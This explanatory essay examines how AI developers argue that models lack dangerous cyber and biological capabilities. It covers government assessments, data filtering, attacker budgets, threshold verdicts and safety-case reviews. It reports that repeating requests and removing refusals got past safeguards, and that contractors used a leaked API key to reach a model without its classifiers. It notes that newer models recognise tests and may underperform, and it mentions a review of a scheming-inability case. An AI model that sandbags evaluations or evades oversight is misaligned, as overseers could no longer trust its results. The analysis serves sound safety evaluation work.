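Government institutes now test leading open models, but three of their assessments from July 2026 fell far short of a worst-case test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) about three weeks after the model's release. It found that the model's cyber capabilities were close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits without malicious framing. CAISI did not test a version with the trained refusals removed. It noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for cyber capabilities or safeguards.

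UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its study of how far open models trail closed ones. Refusals barely hindered the testing, and repeating a request a few times overcame them. The institute made no special effort to improve the models' performance and warned that it had probably underestimated them slightly.

The third assessment came out four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for publishing the weights of Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes reported that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts.

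This result rules out a claim that the model can't carry out an attack of that kind on its own. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The failures on ExploitBench are weaker evidence than they look, because 41 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. They also occurred before anyone had retrained the model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI has since published the weights.

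By contrast, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, gave selected security partners access, and conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the delay and limited access temporary guardrails, and contrasts them with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their strongest cyber models. The model card contains many capability scores but no results from safety tests or for a version retrained to be more dangerous.

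Two weeks of restricted access gives defenders time to fix flaws, but it doesn't make the model less capable. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. Given these results, Z.ai could hardly have made an inability argument about cyberattacks.

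Developers also publish ratings instead of detailed results. Meta's card for its open-weight model Muse Glimmer, reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates chemical and biological risk as no more than moderate. Before using such a rating in an inability argument, a reader needs to know whether it applies to the released model or to the most dangerous version that testers could make from it.

Outside reviewers don't always check what the companies haven't. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that a new voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models did not yet cover open ones.

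### Building inability in by filtering training data

If a model never learns dangerous material, an attacker has to teach it that material instead of just removing its refusals. Filtering the original training data might therefore give an open-weight model a safeguard that is hard to remove.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data from which the researchers had removed material relevant to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods applied after the initial training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

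A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One modern AI chip can do that in roughly ten hours. The result is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but an attacker with the budget that OpenAI assumed could afford far more computing. That attacker would more likely run short of relevant text or of people able to judge it. The models also had only about a seventeenth as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model, so the result may not carry over to a frontier model.

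Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models could still use it, for instance when a search tool retrieved it. An attacker who can find the relevant documents therefore doesn't need to retrain the model. A developer that relies on filtering should test the model with those documents supplied and limit its claim to information that an attacker couldn't find.

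Mild data filtering may have no measurable effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse, they performed about equally well in biology.

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text. Its developers filtered out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes plants, animals and people. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version quickly restored, in some cases, part of the ability the filter was meant to prevent. Even before fine-tuning, simple probes found relevant information in the model's internal activity, so the filter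 had not removed everything.

These results undermine the argument that a model must lack an ability because its training data left out the most obvious examples. The model may have learned related patterns from the remaining data, so developers have to measure the ability after retraining. The results don't establish that Evo 2 could help anyone make a working weapon, which would take much more than better predictions about viral sequences.

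### Stating a claim against an attacker's budget

With unlimited data, expertise and computing, an attacker could train any model to do anything that AI can do. An inability claim about an open-weight model therefore needs to specify the attacker's resources and time. For example, a developer might claim that "an attacker with one machine-learning engineer, $1 million for data and computing, and any document available online cannot retrain this model to score above 40% on these tasks within two years."

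Developers have little shared guidance on where to set that budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes detailed profiling of possible attackers as an underexplored part of testing open-weight models.

To estimate what an attacker could achieve with a given budget, testers can train the model on increasing amounts of data. Suppose a model scores 20% before training, then 24% after 100 examples, 28% after 1,000 and 32% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in data adds 4 points. If the trend continues, and ignoring the cost of computing, the score an attacker can reach with $1 million depends on the cost of each example.

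| Cost per example | Examples for $1 million | Predicted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 50,000 | 34.8% |
| $2 | 500,000 | 38.8% |
| $0.20 | 5 million | 42.8% |

At $20 an example, the claim holds by about 5 points. It fails at 20 cents, which is a plausible price if a newer AI model can write the examples. Wallace and colleagues already had o3 generate some of their training data. The last row extrapolates to 500 times as much data as the testers used, and the real curve could flatten or jump long before that. Testers should match the attacker's training budget as closely as they can afford, and preferably exceed it, because the same training will cost less in later years.

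The budget should also include the cost of running the model. UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

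Fine-tuning matters even if a developer's claim covers only unskilled attackers, because they can download versions of the model that experts have retrained and published. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning when it released its Code World Model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption does not account for versions retrained by other people. Those people may not intend any harm, since training a model for legitimate biology or security work can also improve its dangerous skills.

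The budget should therefore match that of the most capable person likely to publish a retrained version. Someone will almost certainly publish a version with refusals removed. The developer could argue that anyone able to pay for an expensive specialised model would keep it private, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

### When the comparison is with other open models

Many developers justify an open release by arguing that it adds little marginal risk compared with open models that are already public. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss after finding that, on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. The result of such a comparison depends on when it is made.

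Suppose a developer had an open model that scored 40% on ExploitBench. Releasing it in June 2026 would have been a large advance, because the best open model then, GLM-5.2, scored 24%. At the end of July it would still have been an advance on Kimi K3, which scored 32%. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 was available with a reported score of 54%, and the developer could truthfully have said that its model added nothing to the frontier of open models, even though the model could help an attacker as much as in June.

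Several groups have estimated how far open models trail the best closed ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

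UK AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap widened again, because the two organisations used different tests. Epoch AI also put the general lag in May at 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

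Even on one test, the lag depends on the measure. Kimi K3, released in July, averaged 17 steps of the simulated network attack, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 did in February. By that measure, it was about five months behind. But it completed the whole attack once, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

Developers of closed models can use these estimates to judge roughly when attackers may have similar capabilities without the safeguards. The estimates also show how quickly an open model can come to compare more favourably with other open models without becoming any safer. A developer that waits about six months after a dangerous closed model appears may find an open competitor at the same level and argue that its own release adds little. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability this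 way without any single large step, and recommended that developers also assess absolute risk.

The cyber estimates can't substitute for missing evidence about biology. UK AISI cautions against using its results to infer anything about other capabilities. A lag in general capability is an average over many tests, so an open model could trail in programming but match the frontier in virology, particularly if someone fine-tuned it for virology.

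## Deciding when the harm can no longer be ruled out

After the tests, trials and forecasts, a developer has to decide whether its inability argument holds. The evidence may show whether the model has the capability, or it may leave the question unresolved.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50% on a set of tasks. The developer estimates the model's ability as a range to allow for chance, weak elicitation and later improvements.

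| Plausible range | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| 20% to 35% | Inability shown |
| 40% to 60% | Unresolved |
| 55% to 70% | Capability shown |

A developer that publishes only "crossed" or "not crossed" has to report an unresolved result as one or the other. The difference between an unresolved result and a crossed threshold can get lost even within one document. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. In the detailed findings, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that, to be conservative, it treats the model as having the capability. The safeguards are the same either way,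 but the summary states the capability without that uncertainty.

### The burden of proof when the evidence is unresolved

Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, and the costs of the two possible mistakes help explain why. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, C the cost of safeguards, and L the expected loss that the safeguards would prevent if the model has it. The safeguards are worth their cost when

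p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose a capable, unprotected model would have a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. Basic filters would prevent 80% of that expected loss, so L is 0.01 × $500 billion × 0.8, or $4 billion a year. The filters cost $50 million a year, including the time of researchers whose harmless questions they block. They are worth having if p is above $50 million / $4 billion, or 1.25%. The developer would have to be almost 99% sure that the model is incapable before leaving them out.

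Doubt doesn't justify every safeguard. Suppose stricter filters would prevent 90% of the expected loss for $150 million a year. They cost an extra $100 million and prevent an extra $500 million of loss if the model is capable, so they are worth adding only if p, the probability that the model is capable, is above 20%.

Needless safeguards get in the way of legitimate use. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They took effect in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two months later, the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives but still blocked subjects such as virology and toxicology, Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Even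 then, Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use the model for their work.

The developer's costs and benefits differ from society's. In the example, the developer pays for the filters, while most of the loss from a catastrophe falls on other people. If the developer would bear only 1% of that loss, the filters would save it $40 million a year and cost it $50 million, so it would be better off financially without them even if it knew the model was dangerous. Requiring the developer to prove inability guards against this incentive.

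### Precaution in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had run an uplift trial, red-teaming by experts and several virology tests, but still could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company therefore released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections in its policy. In July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

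Once Anthropic had applied these protections, it had to show that they worked. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that they met the company's standard. This control argument replaced the inability argument for novices.

Anthropic could no longer claim that a model can't help a novice, but it still made an inability argument about a more demanding threshold, CBRN-4. It determined in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross this threshold. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about that document, describes the threshold as partly about whether a model could raise a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one.

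### The move to overall risk assessment

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models together.

Under this approach, a developer can accept that a model would be dangerous without safeguards and still call the risk low. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 but, after listing safeguards such as classifiers and access controls, called the catastrophic risk in that category "very low but not negligible".

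That is more realistic than relying on a single test score, but a risk that is low because of a filter stays low only while the filter works. Anthropic notes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place, so readers may not learn whether a low rating depends on those protections.

### Claude Mythos 5 and its successors

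When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. *Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These judgments are compatible because, since May, CB-2 has required a model to substitute for scarce experts, not just help a team significantly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents, accepts that substitution is the main danger to consider but worries about considering only that.

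Mythos 5.1 followed in September and did well on the automated tests related to CB-2. In one, it had to predict and improve the performance of unfamiliar RNA sequences, and it scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. In another, it predicted which modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly, and did better than a simple use of specialised prediction software. Anthropic considers these abilities necessary but not sufficient for novel design work. Because the model had them, the tests could not be used to show inability, and the verdict depended on exercises with people.

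In one of those exercises, five biologists worked on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease, in teams with specialists in using language models. Teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than teams with general microbiologists, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in plant disease.

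That is some evidence against a claim that the model can't replace scarce experts. But the specialists were still modestly better at noticing technical problems, and they may not have been comparable to the world-leading specialists in CB-2. The exercise also had too few teams to settle the question.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, citing weaknesses the experts observed, including a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and applied the same expanded biology safeguards as for Mythos 5. By the definitions above, the verdict was closer to "unresolved" than to "inability shown", and Anthropic's precautions reflected that.

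Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from exercises that gave participants 16 hours. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found pervasive failures of judgement. Mowshowitz agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its decision.

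### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's verdicts on cyberattacks changed much faster, from "not reached" to "reached" in under three months. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 a meaningful advance that did not reach Critical, the highest level in its framework. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach that level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra as its first model to reach Critical. OpenAI had called the question unresolved for only a few weeks.

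A firm verdict seems possible in cybersecurity because researchers can demonstrate a model's abilities safely, report the flaws and let the software's maintainers fix them. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a later specialised model, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI rated this model Critical too.

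Nobody can responsibly demonstrate that a model helps people make a new biological weapon, so the question of whether it can is likely to stay unresolved for longer, however capable the model becomes.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI kept the Critical rating in cybersecurity and the High rating in biology and chemistry. It also rated the model High for AI self-improvement, and this was the first model with that rating that it had released to outsiders. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it is beginning to prepare for the Critical threshold in biology by developing four detailed scenarios.

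### Arguing from a score below a threshold

A developer often argues that a model lacks a capability because it scored below a threshold for it. That conclusion can depend heavily on how the model was scored, as with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

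Both took a test of knowledge related to biological risk. OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on this test is 80%. The scores count only the most common of 32 answers to each question.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score if refusals don't count as correct | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Score if refusals count as correct | Not given | 85.0% |

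The models have identical weights, so the 15-point difference between them can't come from different knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 falls above or below the threshold depending on how refusals are scored. OpenAI counted refusals as correct to allow for capability that safety training might hide, which is the right choice for an inability argument. Scored this way, the model exceeded the High thresholds on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the model's High rating.

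A low score is also weak evidence of inability if the test is poor. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an exercise on getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use, and the model met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. It had to meet them for all ten to reach even the lower of two levels of concern. But the grading could reject workable designs and accept useless ones, so Anthropic didn't treat the result as reassuring and plans to drop the test.

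A limited budget can also lower a model's score. *Review of the CB risk determination* suggests that Anthropic under-elicited Mythos 5.1 on the RNA task. Anthropic gave the model one million tokens, worth about $50, while the human participants had two to three hours. That time would cost at least $300 at the reviewers' assumed pay of $150 to $250 an hour.

The newest models also recognise tests more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic admits this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra underperformed in biology because it recognised a test. OpenAI's High-level tests showed a slight decline, while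 one outside evaluator found large improvements. The discrepancy could also arise because the two sets of tests measure different tasks, but a developer who relies on the lower scores has to rule out underperformance.

### Arguing from a predecessor

Testing every model from scratch is expensive, so developers often compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic likewise described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

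This argument carries over any mistake in the first assessment. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 on some scale of ability, and the testers underestimate every model by 15 points because they use the same weak scaffold for all of them.

| Model | Measured ability | Real ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 80 | 95 |
| Second | 84 | 99 |
| Third | 88 | 103 |

The developer correctly finds that each model is only slightly more capable than the last. But the third model is dangerous, and comparing the models can't reveal this because the error is the same for all three. Repeating the tests doesn't provide independent confirmation either.

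Confidence also declines with each comparison in the chain. If a developer is 85% sure that the first model lacked the capability, and 95% sure that the second is no more capable in the relevant respect, the comparison alone supports only about 81% confidence that the second lacks it. Anthropic argued that Mythos 5.1 did not significantly improve on the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below CB-2. That argument started from a weak position, because Anthropic had already called the verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones.

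It can be hard to tell which of two models is more capable. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test in 2026. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but the order reversed on the new one, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and the reversal is a reason not to infer much from small differences. A model that is "no more capable overall" can still be more capable in the subject relevant to the harm.

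Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2% because the evaluators had given web search to Astra but not to the models they compared it with.

A comparison with another model is much safer when it leads to more protection. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities because it was generally more capable than models the company already treated that way. It likewise gave the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 the protections it had used for Opus 5. If the earlier assessments were wrong, the error leads to needless safeguards rather than an unprotected dangerous model.

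### Arguing from a persistent weakness

Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 depends on four weaknesses that Anthropic called disqualifying. The model rarely produced new ideas, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem instead of challenging it. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of published papers. It also gave overconfident estimates and made plans that ignored stated limits on space or staff.

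A weakness supports an inability argument if the harm requires the missing skill, the attackers can't supply it themselves, and better elicitation doesn't bring it out. The model's lack of new ideas meets these conditions best. Anthropic found that it persisted even when people worked hard on the prompts and software, and a team trying to design a novel weapon presumably needs some new ideas.

The other weaknesses are less convincing evidence that the model cannot meaningfully help. Reviewers found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often. The well-resourced team in CB-2 includes recent PhDs, who should be able to catch many of them. Anthropic also reports that better prompts and software partly fixed these failures, and an attacker can use better prompts and software too.

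The red-teamers used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic suspects had these weaknesses to a greater degree than the released model. The exercise may therefore have understated Mythos 5.1's capabilities. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final version and so kept its verdict, but with modestly less confidence.

If several successive models have shared a weakness, that is some evidence that the next one will too. But developers are trying to remove these weaknesses, because scientists want a model with original ideas and sound judgement. Anyone who argues from a weakness therefore needs to test each model for it, and to state in advance what result would show that it is gone.

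### Relying on expert judgement

Experts can notice problems that an automated test misses, such as a plan that looks complete but would fail in practice, but they can also disagree sharply. Two of the three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave its help a 3 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, which means it was comparable to help from a knowledgeable expert. The third gave it a 0, which means it added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of average affects how capable the model appears.

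Anthropic points out that no expert has yet given a model a 4, the rating for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. With three experts, that rules out very little. If they were a random sample of chemists, the 95% upper bound on the share who would give the model a 4 is

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

Each expert also sees only how the model responds to their own questions. One expert may find a capability that the others missed by asking the right question, so for an inability argument the highest rating deserves more attention than the average. Developers should ask an expert who gave a low rating and one who gave a high rating to read each other's conversations and work out why they disagree.

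### The case for earlier warning levels

Some critics argue that the structure of the thresholds makes "not crossed" the likely verdict. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* describes a "structural downward bias". Evidence that a model can help develop a novel weapon is very hard to obtain, so a lack of proof tends to become a finding that the model falls short of the threshold.

An intermediate warning level would be easier to test. For example, a developer could require extra safeguards once biology experts gave a model a median rating of 2, which on Anthropic's scale means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Mythos 5.1 reached that rating, so under this rule the developer could not avoid the safeguards by arguing that world-leading expertise had not been proven.

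Results for automated AI research can be borderline. Anthropic's threshold covers dramatic acceleration, and the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a newer internal model that he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Because the range includes 2, it doesn't settle whether the pace had doubled, yet Anthropic recorded the threshold as not crossed. Mowshowitz disputed that decision, although he agreed with the one on biology.

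Anthropic does not base this decision on fixed test scores because automated tests cover short, well-defined tasks. They may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive, as well as the difficulties of using a model in a real laboratory. A fixed warning level based on such tests could trigger burdensome restrictions for a model that adds little risk, or fail to trigger them for one that adds a lot. Anthropic also strengthened the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 without waiting for a CB-2 verdict, so in practice it acted as if it had a warning level.

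But the CB-2 verdict did not require the company to do so. A company that adds safeguards voluntarily can also remove them, perhaps under pressure from customers or competitors. A published warning level would let outsiders see when the company had broken a rule. It would also produce more false alarms, but the expected-cost example suggests that these are worth accepting for safeguards with small downsides and much less so for those with large ones. A developer could therefore set a low warning level for monitoring and a higher one for blocking whole areas of research.

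### Where inability claims still carry weight

Inability arguments still matter for older models. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards were less strict and aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying of today's models that "we cannot make that same assurance".

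Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help novices, so it added protections against them. For experts, it relied on an inability argument.

The claim about experts matters in practice. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. In one case, someone at a military research facility sought help with work on making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, supposedly for civilian purposes. The misuse cases in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so attackers don't use only the most capable systems.

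Smaller models also serve as fallbacks. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers it, and Opus 4.8 does the same for cybersecurity. This makes sense only if the fallback model poses less risk with the same request. The margin looks thin on some biology tests. Before Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 was Anthropic's best model on the RNA task, and it beat Mythos 5.1 in two versions of the virus-shell task. Anthropic doesn't rely on inability alone, because Opus 5 also has safeguards, but it should test the fallback model on the kinds of request that Fable blocks.

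### What safeguards must do once the claim lapses

Once an inability claim no longer holds, the developer has to guard every route to the model. Anthropic's protections for CB-1 include classifiers that block dangerous conversations as they happen, controls on who can be exempt from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

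OpenAI faced the same task with cyberattacks. It first restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security teams. Two weeks later it put GPT-6.2, which had comparable capabilities, on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. OpenAI had found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier ones, and adjusting what they would refuse had only partly solved the problem. With a Critical rating, OpenAI could not argue that the model was too weak to help.

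A safeguard's accuracy matters less if some traffic never passes through it. Suppose classifiers stop 99% of harmful requests, but 5% of those requests arrive by a route without classifiers. The share that gets through is

0.95 × 1% + 5% ≈ 6%

That is six times what the classifiers' accuracy suggests, and it rises further if attackers learn about the unprotected route.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a gap of this kind. From May 2025, when the company first released a model with these classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but many of the vendors could not have screened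 out even a CB-1 attacker. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted reviewers.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read a random 30 of those 378 and all of the remaining 62. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

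This is fairly good evidence that no large-scale misuse took place, provided Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous conversations reliably. The red-teaming transcripts are weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, including as a red-teamer, and a red-teamer could have asked dangerous questions without arousing suspicion. Staff could have read all 378 transcripts instead of 30. Finding nothing in those 30 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 34 harmful transcripts in the full set.

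In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and blocked the access the same day.

Anthropic concluded that similar, undiscovered problems had become more likely. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the company raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Its February risk report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so the gap would have stayed hidden even if the classifiers had scored perfectly on the traffic they checked.

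## Reviewing an inability argument

A developer that makes an inability argument usually chooses the tests, sets the passing scores and plans to earn money from the release. Even honest staff may stop looking for problems once the results seem reassuring. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite a worse case from another industry, in which the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years.

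Few AI companies commit to internal checks against this conflict of interest. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, seven got zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

An outside reviewer has less reason to want a particular answer, and can work through an inability argument in six steps:

1. Find out which decision the argument supports.
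2. Check that the developer has defined the harm, the system and the period for which the claim holds.
3. List the defeaters, the ways its claims could be false despite sound evidence.
4. Look for counter-examples to the premise about what the harm requires.
5. Weigh the evidence by asking how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false.
6. Write the strongest case against the conclusion.

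### How six people reviewed DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers applied these steps to Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which came to roughly four person-months across the group. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's opinion would steer the others. These early notes contained many of the problems the group later worked out in detail, which suggests that even a short review is worth doing.

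The reviewers couldn't tell which decision the case supported. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but may have meant it only as research. The reviewers chose to judge it by the standard for a real deployment decision, which is stricter than the usual standard for a research paper.

DeepMind also hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They drew partly on New York's RAISE Act, which they describe as setting the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

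DeepMind also didn't specify whether its claim covered only the model or included the scaffold, long-term memory and tools that employees might use with it. The case concerned "internal deployment", which could mean use only within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model with access to the code for Search or Android could do far more damage than one that only helps a research team.

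DeepMind extended the claim to "immediate successors" over a four-month period, but gave no measurable condition that would end it sooner. During those months the company would be trying to improve planning and other useful skills, and those improvements could undermine the claim. A reviewer should therefore ask when the claim expires and which test result would end it early.

### Looking for counter-examples

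Two reviewers listed defeaters to the argument line by line, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The group also searched for counter-examples to DeepMind's premise that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company.

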